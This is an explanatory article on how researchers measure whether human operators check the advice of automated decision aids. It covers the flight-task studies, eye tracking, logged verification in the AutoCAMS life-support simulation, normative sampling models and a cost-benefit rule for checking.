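# Measuring whether operators check automated advice: eye tracking and logged verification

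## Why the error alone does not show whether the operator checked

A decision aid is an automated system that gives an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation, which a person may accept or reject. Airliners carry decision aids that warn of engine trouble, hospitals use them to mark suspicious areas on X-ray images, and recruiters use them to rank applicants. The operator is the person who works with the aid and is responsible for the decision. In most of these settings, the operator also has access to raw data, which are the readings, images or documents that let them check the advice independently of the aid. Verification means inspecting raw data to test the advice before acting on it. Researchers can record verification as it happens by tracking the operator's eyes, or by hiding each piece of raw data until the operator opens it with an action that the computer logs.

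Suppose a satellite navigation device directs a driver to turn left into a street with a no-entry sign at its entrance. The driver is the operator, and the sign is raw data. A driver who turns anyway makes a commission error, which means following wrong advice. Now suppose the device normally warns of lower speed limits but gives no warning on one stretch of road. A driver who passes the roadside limit sign without slowing makes an omission error, which means failing to act because the aid gave no alert.

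Automation bias and complacency may both lie behind such errors. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Complacency here means checking automation less than a stated standard requires. Without that standard, the word becomes a reproach. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) point out in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that researchers disagree about what complacency is and how to measure it, and that the term passes judgement on the operator.

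### The simulated flight task

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA on this line of research, *Automation*, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target in one quadrant of the screen, a continuous task that took most of their attention. A second quadrant held a map, and participants pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint. A third held gauges, and they pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the participants also had an automated monitoring aid in the fourth quadrant, which announced these events and gave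 instructions for responding to them.

The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, stayed silent on six, and gave a wrong directive on the other six. The experimenters told the aided participants that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Afterwards every one of them correctly recalled that the gauges and the map were accurate.

The aided group missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, or 41%, while the unaided group missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. (The NASA report's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but the report's own mean works out to 59%.) Aided participants also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or about 65%. Only one person followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. These percentages are averages over events, not the share of people who were misled.

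The aided group still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the unaided group. But the unaided group caught nearly all of the six events that the aid missed, so something about having the aid, rather than hard-to-read gauges, produced the omission errors. The commission errors can't be compared with an unaided baseline, because a person without an aid has no advice to follow.

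### Three explanations for one button press

Suppose the aid gives a wrong directive, announcing that a gauge is in the red when it shows a normal value, and the participant presses the button. The computer records the press, and the experimenters score it as a commission error because it matches the directive. At least three different things could have happened before the press.

The participant may have been busy with the joystick and never looked at the gauge. They may have looked at it without taking in what it showed, which researchers call looking without seeing. Or they may have read the gauge correctly, noticed the conflict, and sided with the aid. The driver at the no-entry sign could likewise have never looked at the sign, looked at it without taking it in, or decided that the device must know about a new road layout.

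Skitka, Mosier and Burdick named two of these routes, failing to seek out other information and discounting it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, added inattentive processing after their own experiments suggested that it happens. Skitka notes that the aid's wrong directives called for action where the gauges generally called for none, so some presses that look like overruling the gauges may reflect a preference for acting over not acting, whoever recommends it.

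Skitka tested indirectly whether people in the simulator had failed to check the gauges or had read and discounted them. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a flight computer and the engine gauges blamed different engines, stated how reliable each source was, and asked which engine they would shut down. Over 18 such choices, the students showed no average preference for the computer, and she concluded that people in the simulator had probably failed to check. The result is suggestive, but the scenario put both sources in front of the students and removed the joystick. It shows that people can weigh the two sources sensibly when they have clearly read both, but it does not show what people in the simulator had read while using the joystick.

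Omission errors seem to have more than one possible cause, although Skitka treats them as lapses of vigilance. Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks possible cancers on mammograms, and describe several ways a reader might miss a cancer that the software failed to mark. The reader may search the image less thoroughly, or may find the suspicious feature but, because it is unmarked, demand stronger evidence than usual before recalling the patient. In the second case, the error occurs even though the reader looked at the feature.

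How to prevent the error depends on its cause. If operators do not look at the gauge, it may help to lighten their other tasks, place the gauge next to the alert, or make them open the reading before they can accept the advice. If they look but do not take in the reading, requiring them to look will increase glances without reducing errors. A better remedy might be a display that makes the mismatch hard to miss, or a requirement to state the reading aloud. If they see the conflict and follow the advice anyway, neither kind of change helps much, and their belief about which source is more often right needs correcting.

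A second experiment in the NASA report shows how hard it is to choose a remedy without knowing whether operators checked. Skitka had 144 students do the flight task, alone or in pairs. She told some that they could verify the aid's directives and others that they must. A third group was also told to verify, but first learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every directive. The order to verify, the on-screen prompt and the second crew member made no detectable difference to commission errors. Teaching participants about the errors reduced commission errors, from an average of 3.84 wrong directives followed out of six under the ordinary instructions to 2.59. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

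The instruction "you must verify" may have failed because the students ignored it, or because they obeyed but glanced at the gauge and took nothing in. The error counts fit both explanations, and they also do not show why the training worked. Alberdi and colleagues warn of the same problem in design. A rule that makes the reader record a provisional decision before seeing the software's marks is meant to counter reduced search. It may achieve nothing if the real problem is a raised threshold, and it may do harm if the extra step adds time pressure.

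### The proposal of 2010

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed two largely separate literatures, one on complacency in monitoring automation and one on automation bias in using decision aids. They argued that the two phenomena overlap and that attention plays a central part in both. Because error rates could not show how large a part, they called for "microanalyses" of what operators attend to, using eye tracking, an explicit verification procedure, or both. In an explicit verification procedure, raw data stay hidden until the operator opens them by a logged action.

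They also conjectured that such studies would find that how far attention explains these errors depends on whether the contradicting information is available, how salient it is (how strongly its appearance draws attention), and how much time, movement or mental effort it takes to obtain and interpret. Not having looked is a fairly good explanation for following the advice when the contradicting value is three menus down, but presumably a poor one when a large red warning beside the advice contradicts it.

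The conjecture is based on a model of how operators come to pay less attention to raw data. They start with some readiness to rely on automation uncritically, which depends on the system (for example, how reliable and consistent it is) and on the person's attitudes and character. Whether this readiness reduces attention depends on the situation, above all on how many other tasks compete for it. An operator who pays less attention gradually loses track of the true state of the system, but this leads to a visible error only when the aid fails. Two feedback loops then change the initial readiness. In the first, the operator skips a check and nothing bad happens, which makes the next skipped check more likely. In the second, the aid fails with consequences that the operator notices, and the readiness to rely on it falls. Manzey and colleagues found that failures of an aid had stronger effects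 than experience of its working reliably, so the two loops may not be equally strong.

If the model is roughly right, counting commission errors also fails to distinguish an operator who never checks from a careful one while the advice is correct, because neither makes any. A record of checking shows the difference on every trial, including the great majority on which the aid is right.

### Why trust ratings are not a substitute

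Asking operators how far they trust the aid is not a reliable way to infer how much they check it, though it would be much easier than measuring checking directly. Trust is an attitude, while checking is something people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly distinguishes trust as a subjective perception from reliance as behaviour. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) reviewed the available measures and listed the practical objections to questionnaires. A questionnaire given during the task interrupts it, so researchers give it rarely and miss changes in between, while one given afterwards depends on memory. The answers also do not consistently match what people do.

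In the flight task, for example, participants estimated the aid's reliability at about 81 or 82%, when it was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct directives. They still followed most of its wrong directives. In the mammography research, too, the software could induce errors despite reported mistrust of it.

More recent studies of AI systems support this. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. Participants could click to open two evidence documents per claim. Trust ratings correlated moderately with following the system's advice (r = .425) but more weakly with how often people reported basing a decision on the evidence (r = −.29), so trust accounted for about 8% of the variation in reported evidence use. Click records showed that 64% of participants opened both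 documents for every claim, yet participants as a whole accepted the system's wrong verdicts 36% of the time. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, found no detectable link between trust and double-checking among 153 frequent chatbot users (r = .01), but the study measured each with a single survey question, so this is weak evidence about behaviour.

A log of checks should not be treated as a trust score either. Kohn and colleagues caution that behaviour also reflects workload and perceived risk, so an operator who skips a check may be overloaded rather than trusting.

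### The steps of a study

A study that records the checking itself goes through roughly the following steps.

1. The researcher sets the standard, listing for each piece of advice the raw data that an operator would need in order to confirm or refute it.
2. The researcher builds the task so that checks leave a record, through clicks, gaze or both. In the simulated life-support system that Manzey and colleagues used, a click on a tank, flow meter or history graph opened the reading for ten seconds, and two to four readings were enough to test most diagnoses.
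3. The researcher decides when the aid will be wrong, how often, and after how long a run of correct advice. Because of the feedback loops, this choice can itself change how much people check.
4. During the session the computer logs which sources the operator inspects on every trial, in what order, how often and for how long, together with the final decision.
5. For each error, the researcher compares the decision with the record. A necessary source that the operator never opened points to not looking. If the operator did open it, looking without seeing and overruling both remain possible, and separating them takes further evidence, such as what the operator can report about the reading.
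6. To test the 2010 conjecture, the researcher changes the salience of the contradicting information or the cost of reaching it, and observes whether checking changes too.
7. Last comes the question of how far the result carries, for instance from students watching gauges to radiologists reading images or recruiters working down a ranked list.

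## Deciding how much checking would have been enough

A log may show that an operator opened two readings before accepting a diagnosis, but whether that was careless depends on how many a sensible operator would have opened. In *Attention and complacency*, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) argued that researchers may infer complacency only after working out an optimal rate of sampling and finding that the operator sampled less often. In their terms, an operator who samples less than the optimum is complacent, one who samples more is sceptical, and one who matches it is eutactic.

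They objected most to inferring complacency from a missed signal. An operator who divides attention perfectly among ten gauges will still sometimes be looking at one when another goes wrong. *Complacency*, an article on accident investigations by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their remark that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

A study needs a normative model, which is a stated standard of sufficient checking to compare with what operators did. Engineers have had a candidate standard for continuously moving gauges since the 1960s. For a single piece of advice, the researcher usually has to build the standard by analyzing the task.

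### How often to look at a moving gauge

In *The human operator as a monitor and controller of multidegree of freedom systems*, John Senders (1964) borrowed his standard from the sampling theorem in communication engineering. If a signal contains no frequency above some limit W, called the bandwidth, an observer can reconstruct it completely by sampling it more than 2W times a second, but generally not by sampling more slowly. For example, if a pointer swings back and forth once every two seconds, a person who glances at it exactly that often finds it in the same place each time and may conclude that it is not moving.

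Senders reasoned that an ideal observer would glance at each dial at a rate proportional to its bandwidth. Five undergraduates watched four dials whose pointers moved unpredictably, with bandwidths from 0.08 to 0.64 Hz (cycles per second), and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. They practised for an hour a day over 30 days while a film camera recorded their eyes. Eisma (2021), in *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction*, reports that their glances per second fit the line 0.05 + 2.44W, where W is the bandwidth in Hz, with a correlation of 0.98. These practised observers looked at each dial a little more often than the sampling theorem requires.

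The same reasoning also gives the share of an observer's time that each dial requires. A dial with a bandwidth of 0.48 Hz needs 0.96 glances a second, so if each glance lasts 0.3 seconds, that dial takes up 29% of the observer's time. The bandwidths of the four dials in the experiment add up to 1.20 Hz, so together they take up 2 × 1.20 × 0.3 = 0.72, or 72%. If the total for a display exceeds 100%, nobody can monitor it to this standard.

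The close fit disappeared when two dials were added. In further experiments from the 1960s, part of the work behind *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966), five high-school students watched six dials with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz. The slope of glance rate against bandwidth fell from 2.44 to 0.61. According to the fitted line, the students looked at the fastest dial about 0.47 times a second, where the theorem requires 0.96, and at the slowest about 0.20 times, where it requires 0.06. By that standard they were complacent about the fastest dial and sceptical about the slowest. Senders suggested that they were overloaded, or forgot what the slow dials had shown. But the six bandwidths, like the original four, add up to 1.20 Hz, so with 0.3-second glances the theorem gives both tasks the same load, and something it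 leaves out must have changed.

Senders also suggested that people may read a pointer's speed as well as its position, in which case W glances a second are enough. The fastest dial then requires only 0.48 glances a second, which is almost exactly the students' rate. The students therefore did either half the required checking or all of it, depending on whether we assume people can read speed at a glance.

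Each experiment had only five participants, so the results needed repeating. Eisma and colleagues showed six dials to 86 university students and recorded their gaze 2,000 times a second. Their line, 0.20 + 0.64W, was almost the same as Senders's 0.18 + 0.61W, although the students had practised for 20 seconds and Senders's participants for at least ten hours. Average glances lasted roughly 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, depending on the dial, so sampling all six dials at 2W would take about 125% of the available time. A researcher who used 2W as the norm would therefore find every participant complacent about at least one dial, whatever they did. Moray and Inagaki would blame the display in such a case.

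Eisma's data also suggest why so little practice was enough. The students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, and fast-moving pointers also attracted glances, so they were not looking on a fixed schedule. The slope also depended on the layout. It was 1.00 with the fast dials in the middle of the display and 0.44 in the layout that required the most eye movement.

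Senders had expected people to take account of what they last saw. He compared the task to reading beside a swimming pool while an infant crawls on the grass. A sensible reader looks up sooner if the infant was near the water at the last look. If a dial last showed the value y, the best prediction of its value t seconds later is ρy, where ρ is the correlation between the signal and itself t seconds later. The uncertainty around that prediction is σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the signal's standard deviation. As time passes, ρ falls towards zero and the last reading becomes less informative.

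Eisma works through the example of a 0.48 Hz dial with a standard deviation of 100 degrees and a limit at 100 degrees, last seen at 70 degrees. A tenth of a second after the look, the chance that the pointer is beyond the limit is 3.6%. By the same formulas, the chance peaks at about 24% just under half a second after the look, then drifts back towards 16%, the figure for a dial nobody has looked at. On this account, a eutactic observer looks again once the chance passes some tolerable level. The formulas do not determine that level, because it depends on how serious a missed crossing would be.

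In *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, de Winter, Eisma and Cabrall scored how often each of the same 86 students was looking at the right dial when its pointer crossed the threshold. Across students, this score correlated 0.78 with the share of crossings they detected. The score predicts performance well, but it would be a harsh standard because two pointers can cross at nearly the same moment, and the students detected only about half of the crossings.

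The sampling theorem is hard to apply outside such displays. An X-ray image or a job application does not change while someone examines it, so it has no bandwidth. Senders's dials moved independently and all counted equally, but the readings of cockpit instruments depend on one another, and missing one event may be far more serious than missing another. The theorem also concerns reconstructing a whole signal, which is more than an operator needs to do to check one diagnosis.

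Researchers can't set a standard for enough checking simply by copying how often experts look at each instrument. In 1950 Paul Fitts and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 40 pilots during landings and took frequent glances at an instrument as a sign of its importance. Moray later pointed out that the pilots may have looked at those instruments more often just because their pointers moved faster. Fitts had not recorded the instrument readings that would have settled the matter.

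Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, built a standard for a more complex display, a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and looked for the one with the lowest penalty. The optimum was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to earlier data, people whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty, but their monitoring became more efficient over time. Complacency should have had the opposite effect, so Bagheri and Jamieson doubted that it explained the poor monitoring.

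A simpler approach is to ask an expert. In *Developing a Feedback System to Augment Monitoring Performance of Aircraft Pilots*, Fortmann, Suck and colleagues asked a pilot how relevant each information source is in each phase of flight, and how many seconds a crew may leave it unchecked. For the primary flight display, the pilot allowed 10 seconds during take-off and 120 in cruise. For the view out of the window, the limits were 5 and 600 seconds respectively. These limits are easy to compare with gaze data, but they depend on the expert's judgement, and Fortmann and colleagues concede that one pilot's judgement is not very reliable.

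### Which readings settle a diagnosis

When an aid offers a single diagnosis, the standard can be a list of sources to inspect. Manzey and colleagues analysed each fault in their simulated life-support system and drew up two lists. The necessary sources are those an operator needs to confirm or refute the advice unambiguously. The relevant sources also include useful but dispensable ones. Manzey and colleagues treated this analysis as a model of eutactic sampling. For the most complex faults, checking the advice required two control actions as well as two readings, because the readings alone could not distinguish between two possible diagnoses.

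A small example, constructed for illustration, shows how to derive such a list. An aid reports "blocked valve". The fault could instead be a leak or a failed sensor, and the operator can open three sources:

| Source | Blocked valve | Leak | Failed sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | low | low | normal |
| Tank level | steady | falling | steady |
| Pressure history | gradual change | gradual change | sudden change |

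No single source confirms that a valve is blocked. Low flow or a gradual pressure change could also mean a leak, and a steady tank level could also mean a failed sensor. Checking tank level along with either flow or pressure history is enough, because only a blocked valve combines a steady tank level with low flow or with a gradual pressure change. An operator who checks only flow and pressure history can't rule out a leak, which looks the same as a blocked valve on both.

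Suppose the researcher's scoring key lists tank level and flow as the necessary sources. An operator who opens tank level and pressure history has tested the diagnosis completely but scores one out of two, the same as an operator who opens flow and pressure history and cannot rule out a leak. The researcher should instead list every sufficient combination of sources and count a check as complete if the operator opened every source in at least one of them.

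Refuting the aid's diagnosis can take fewer sources than confirming it. If the real fault is a leak, an operator who opens the tank level first sees it falling and knows that the aid is wrong. Under a scoring key that requires the same sources on every trial, this operator would lose marks for not opening the flow reading, even though the check worked. The key therefore has to depend on what the sources showed on that trial and the order in which the operator opened them.

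The list also depends on which alternatives the researcher includes. If the tank gauge itself can fail, a steady tank level no longer rules out a leak, so the operator needs another source. But an operator who noticed the tank level shortly before the alert may not need to open it again. Manzey and colleagues counted only what participants opened between the alarm and the first repair order. This makes scoring clear but leaves out what they had learned from earlier looks. A researcher can reduce such problems by having someone who knows the system work through the table, and by trying it on a few operators who explain why they opened each source.

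The choice between the two lists can change whether operators are judged complacent. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants opened a smaller share of the relevant readings as the session went on, but they kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. They were growing complacent if judged by the longer list of relevant readings, but learning what they could leave out if judged by the shorter list of necessary ones.

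### When a check is worth its cost

Both lists describe complete verification but leave out whether it is worth the effort. To calculate that, let r be the probability that the aid's advice is right (its reliability), L the loss from following wrong advice, c the time and effort a check takes, and d the probability that a check catches an error when there is one.

An operator who never checks loses (1 − r) × L on average per piece of advice. One who always checks pays c every time and still suffers the loss when the check fails to catch the error, which makes c + (1 − r) × (1 − d) × L. Checking is cheaper on average when

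(1 − r) × d × L > c.

Suppose a check takes 8 seconds and catches 70% of errors, and a wrong decision wastes 600 seconds. If the aid is right 98% of the time, a check saves 0.02 × 0.7 × 600 = 8.4 seconds on average, slightly more than it takes. At 99%, it saves only 4.2 seconds, so checking loses time overall. The break-even reliability is about 98.1%.

The experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggests that 0.7 is a realistic value for d, even for someone who opens the right readings. When the aid gave its one wrong diagnosis, 18 of 42 participants followed it, and 11 of those 18 had opened every necessary reading. Even if all 24 who avoided the error had also done so, complete checks would have caught the error in only 24 of 35 cases, or 69%.

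The rule treats a check as all or nothing, but operators can stop halfway. In the valve example, suppose that each reading takes 4 seconds, that the aid is right 98% of the time, and that three quarters of its errors are leaks and the rest failed sensors. Opening the tank level exposes the leaks and saves an average of 0.02 × 0.75 × 0.7 × 600 = 6.3 seconds. Opening the flow reading as well exposes the failed sensors, which saves another 2.1 seconds but takes another 4. The net saving is therefore 2.3 seconds with the tank level alone and 0.4 seconds with both readings. An operator who makes the better choice and opens only the tank level would look complacent when judged by the list of necessary sources, having opened half of them.

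Even an operator who follows the rule perfectly makes commission errors. At 99% reliability, the optimal policy in the example is never to check, so the operator follows wrong advice in one of every hundred decisions on average. Such an error does not show that the operator was complacent. Moray and Inagaki made the same point about missed signals.

The rule leaves out the possibility that a check leads the operator to reject correct advice, which would make checking less worthwhile. It also leaves out what operators learn from checking. An operator who never checks may not notice that the aid has deteriorated, so occasional checks can be worthwhile even when the immediate benefit of each one does not justify it. The rule makes the right amount of checking depend on the aid's reliability, whereas Bagheri and Jamieson's model did not. Reasonable models can differ on whether a better aid should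 be checked less often, so a researcher who calls a rate of checking optimal has to state the model behind it.

### Whether an operator can neglect checks rationally

Parasuraman and Manzey argued in their 2010 review that comparing operators with a normative model rules out rational reasons for skipping checks. This holds if the model accounts for the automation's reliability and the time and effort of checking, at least to the extent that the estimates are right. An operator who skips a check whose benefit would have outweighed the time and effort has checked too little.

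The life-support experiments, however, used complete verification as the norm. This norm is the same whether the aid is right 60% or 99.9% of the time, and whether a mistake wastes a minute or kills someone. An operator who checks less than this leaves some doubt about the advice, but may have judged correctly that removing the doubt was not worth the effort. Comparing operators with such a norm therefore cannot by itself rule out rational neglect.

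The life-support simulation shows how hard it can be to decide how much checking is enough. Manzey and colleagues had the aid give 18 correct diagnoses before a wrong one, so it was right about 95% of the time. If a two-reading check takes 8 seconds and catches 70% of errors, it is worthwhile only when a wrong repair loses more than about 217 seconds. A repair takes 60 seconds, and even with another minute or two to find the real fault, the time lost might be less than that. But a participant who took the simulation seriously, and thought of a crew running out of oxygen, would consider the loss far greater and check every time.

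Participants also did not know how reliable the aid was. They could infer little from 18 correct diagnoses in a row, since an aid that is right only 85% of the time would get all 18 right about one time in 20. An operator with no other information could reasonably believe that the aid's reliability was above or below the break-even point.

Manzey and colleagues told participants that the aid's reliability was high but not perfect, and explicitly warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. This strengthens the case for calling incomplete checking complacent, because participants had been told to check.

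But the instruction doesn't change any of the quantities in the rule. It gives the operator another reason to check, which is the wish to do as one is told or to avoid a reprimand. If that reason is worth s to the operator each time, checking is worthwhile when (1 − r) × d × L + s is greater than c. The experimenters paid each participant €70 for completing the study, so s may have been small, but it could be large in a hospital or an airline. An employer may also have good reason to require checks that employees don't find worthwhile, because the loss from a mistake falls mostly on patients or passengers. An operator who skips those checks can be acting rationally in their own interest and still be complacent by the employer's standard.

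The disagreement therefore depends largely on what a study claims. Complete verification is the right norm for a claim that operators did not do all the checking they were told to do, and the instruction then matters a great deal. To claim that operators checked less than was worthwhile, the researcher needs values for r, d, L and c, and should fix them before looking at the data. One way is to reward participants with points, deducting stated amounts for each second spent and each wrong decision, and to tell them how often the aid is right. In field studies, where these values are uncertain, the researcher can repeat the calculation over a plausible range and call operators complacent only if they fall short across the whole range.

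## Making each check leave a record: explicit verification procedures

In the flight task, the gauges and the map stayed on the screen, so participants could check a directive with a glance that the computer could not record. An explicit verification procedure replaces the glance with an action that the computer can log.

In an early variant, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a flight task like the one Skitka describes in the NASA report, but participants could verify the aid's directives on a second monitor. The study examined accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's performance to someone else. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with the aid.

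Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, reported a similar pattern among students and commercial pilots. Those who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors. But conscientious participants may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The 2000 study avoided this problem by assigning accountability.

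If one action brings up all the raw data, the log shows that a participant checked, but not which readings they used or whether those were enough. To compare the readings a participant checked with a list of the necessary ones, the researcher needs a separate action for each reading.

### The simulated life-support system

The best-known task of this kind is AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's air supply. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trace it to the Cabin Air Management System, an earlier simulation that Hockey and colleagues developed to study how stress affects complex work. Manzey and colleagues used a revised version, AutoCAMS 2.0, in the experiments already mentioned.

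Five subsystems control oxygen, nitrogen (and with it cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. They normally keep every value within its target range automatically. Nine faults can occur, all in the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem. They include blocked, leaking and stuck-open valves and defective sensors.

When a fault occurs, a master alarm comes on and a counter shows how much time has passed. The aid, AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent), displays a diagnosis, which the operator can accept at once or test first. The screen shows the tanks, the flow meters and a graph for each subsystem, but hides their readings. Clicking a tank or flow meter shows its current value, and clicking a graph shows the past four minutes. Each reading disappears after ten seconds, and the operator has to click again to see it.

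The operator then orders the repair, which takes 60 seconds. With most versions of the aid, the operator must keep the affected subsystem in range by hand during that time. If the repair was correct, the alarm turns green and the system runs automatically again. If not, the alarm stays red until the operator finds and repairs the real fault.

The operator has to do two other tasks at the same time. One is to record the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds. The other is to click as fast as possible on an icon that appears about twice a minute, supposedly to test the radio link with the spacecraft. Without these tasks, an operator would have little to do during an alarm except check the aid, and would give up almost nothing by checking. The computer logs these tasks too, which helps researchers find out what an operator was doing instead of opening a reading.

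### What participants need to know first

A participant may leave a reading closed because they don't know it matters. Researchers have to rule this out before treating a missing click as a skipped check.

Manzey and colleagues therefore spent a four-and-a-half-hour session teaching participants how the subsystems work and how to identify and manage every fault. The session ended with a written test of these procedures, which all participants passed. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey describe a stricter test. Participants practised identifying seven faults without the aid for about four hours, then worked through a 45-minute trial on a second day. The researchers admitted only those who met a criterion fixed in advance, and then introduced the aid.

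The practical trial is better evidence than the written test, because someone may be able to list the readings that distinguish a leak from a blocked valve but fail to open and compare them in time when the next carbon dioxide entry is due.

Starting the experiment with a period without the aid serves the same purpose. In the first block of Manzey and colleagues' experiment, nobody had the aid, and the first repair order was correct for 81 to 87% of faults, depending on the group. Most participants could therefore diagnose most faults from the raw data while doing the other tasks. But about one first order in seven was wrong, so gaps in knowledge may explain some of the incomplete checking later. The log from such a block also records which readings each person opens without a diagnosis to rely on, so researchers can compare that person's later checks with it.

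It also helps to have some participants who never get the aid. In the experiment, 13 of the 14 participants without the aid correctly identified the fault that the aid misdiagnosed, so the raw data were sufficient for people with this training to diagnose it.

Participants must also know that the aid can fail. Manzey and colleagues told them so, but the aid was right on every practice trial. Letting participants see a failure during training affects the results, as the experiments below show.

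If researchers screen out everyone who fails the test, their results apply to competent operators and may underestimate how often less competent ones skip checks. Excluding people for their behaviour during the experiment is riskier still, because in a study of whether people skip steps, it can remove the behaviour being measured. Bahner and colleagues, for example, dropped one of their 24 participants because he had not followed the prescribed procedure for detecting faults, though that may have been justified.

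### Scoring a click log

Manzey and colleagues calculated three scores from the log:

- Verification time runs from the alarm until the operator sends the first repair order, whether or not that order is correct.
- AVIS-R (automation verification information sampling, relevant) is the number of relevant sources the operator opened in that period, divided by the number of relevant sources for the diagnosis.
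- AVIS-N is the same proportion for the necessary sources. If testing a diagnosis also requires control actions, these count as items on the list.

The valve example from the previous section shows how the scores work. The aid reports a blocked valve. All three sources (flow, tank level and pressure history) are relevant, and the researcher's key lists tank level and flow as necessary. The following log is invented:

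| Seconds from alarm | Event |
|---|---|
| −6 | Operator opens tank level |
| 0 | Alarm comes on and the aid reports "blocked valve" |
| 3 | Operator opens flow |
| 7 | Operator opens carbon dioxide level to record it |
| 11 | Operator opens pressure history |
| 16 | Operator opens flow again |
| 22 | Operator orders repair of a blocked valve |
| 26 | Operator opens tank level |

Verification time is 22 seconds. Between the alarm and the repair order, the operator opened two of the three relevant sources, flow and pressure history, so AVIS-R is 2/3, or 67%. Only flow is one of the two necessary sources, so AVIS-N is 1/2, or 50%. The second look at flow doesn't change either score, and the carbon dioxide level is not on the list of relevant or necessary sources.

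Verification time is the easiest of the three measures to record but the hardest to interpret. In this example, it includes about four seconds of recording carbon dioxide, as well as time spent reading the diagnosis, thinking about it and finding the repair in the menu. An operator who ignores the raw data while busy with something else can have the same verification time as one who checks everything quickly.

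Averaging these proportions can also hide how operators checked. Suppose every diagnosis has two necessary sources, and the average AVIS-N is 93.5%. Operators may have checked 87% of the diagnoses completely and opened one of the two sources for the other 13%, or they may have checked 93.5% completely and accepted the rest without opening either source. These patterns need different remedies, so a study should also report how many diagnoses operators checked completely, partly and not at all, and whether the incomplete checks came from a few people or from everyone.

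### Choices that change the score

The operator in the log opened the tank level reading six seconds before the alarm, and with a ten-second reveal it stayed on the screen until four seconds after. Under the rule Manzey and colleagues used, this look does not count because it began before the alarm. If the researcher counts every reading visible during the period, both proportions rise to 100%.

Such overlaps are probably common. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, participants clicked on an average of 14 to 19 readings a minute in the two minutes before a fault. If each reading stayed open for its full ten seconds, two or three would have been open when the alarm came on. Some of these were surely irrelevant to the fault, and a relevant reading may not yet have changed when the operator saw it. But a researcher can score the data both ways and see whether the conclusion changes.

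Studies also differ in when they start counting checks. In Bahner and colleagues' version of the task, operators had to click an icon to acknowledge the alarm, and the researchers counted only readings opened after that click. If an operator looked at the tank before acknowledging the alarm, that look would not be counted, but it would be if counting started at the alarm.

The period should end with the operator's decision. For an aid that carries out the repair itself, Reichenbach and colleagues ended it when the participant confirmed or vetoed the diagnosis. If the period instead ran until the operator ordered the correct repair, an operator who accepted wrong advice, saw that the alarm stayed red and then opened every reading would score as a careful checker. The last click in the invented log should not count either, because the operator opened the tank level four seconds after ordering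 the repair, perhaps because of second thoughts, when it could no longer influence the order.

How long a reading should stay open depends on what the operator has to read from it. A tank level that is falling slowly looks steady if it is visible for only two seconds. Short reveals also make it harder to compare two readings, because the operator has to remember one value while opening the next. Long reveals make the log less informative. If readings stayed open for 20 seconds, the tank level in the example would be visible until 14 seconds after the alarm, and the operator could test the diagnosis with a single logged click, on flow. Whatever the length, the log records only that a reading was available, not whether the operator looked at it or for how long.

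For a single diagnosis, it makes sense to count each source once, since opening the flow meter five times cannot replace opening the tank. Repeated openings are still worth logging, because they may mean that the operator was comparing two values or had forgotten the first one after an interruption. They matter more when an operator is watching for faults that the aid may fail to announce, because the system can change at any time. Bahner and colleagues therefore used clicks per minute to measure how closely participants watched the system while no alarm was on, and a proportion like AVIS-R to measure how thoroughly they tested a diagnosis.

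Some checks require two control actions as well as two readings. If only readings counted, an operator who opened both but took neither action would score 100% without finishing the check. Manzey and colleagues also gave credit for correctly performed actions, so this operator would score two out of four. However, an operator may adjust the oxygen supply to test the diagnosis or just to keep the crew breathing, and the log records both in the same way.

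### The first experiments with the aid

Manzey's laboratory first compared participants' checks with a list of this kind in an experiment published in 2008. It tested whether training could make the 24 participants, who used an earlier version of AutoCAMS, check more. The researchers told one group that the aid could fail. The other group also received some wrong diagnoses from the aid during training.

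Both groups then tested the aid's diagnoses less thoroughly than the list required, though the group that had experienced failures checked significantly more than the group that had only heard about them. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of the participants (five people) followed it. Commission errors were more common among those who had checked less. But incomplete checking did not always lead to an error, and Manzey and colleagues note that a minority of people in these early experiments followed wrong advice even after opening all the necessary information.

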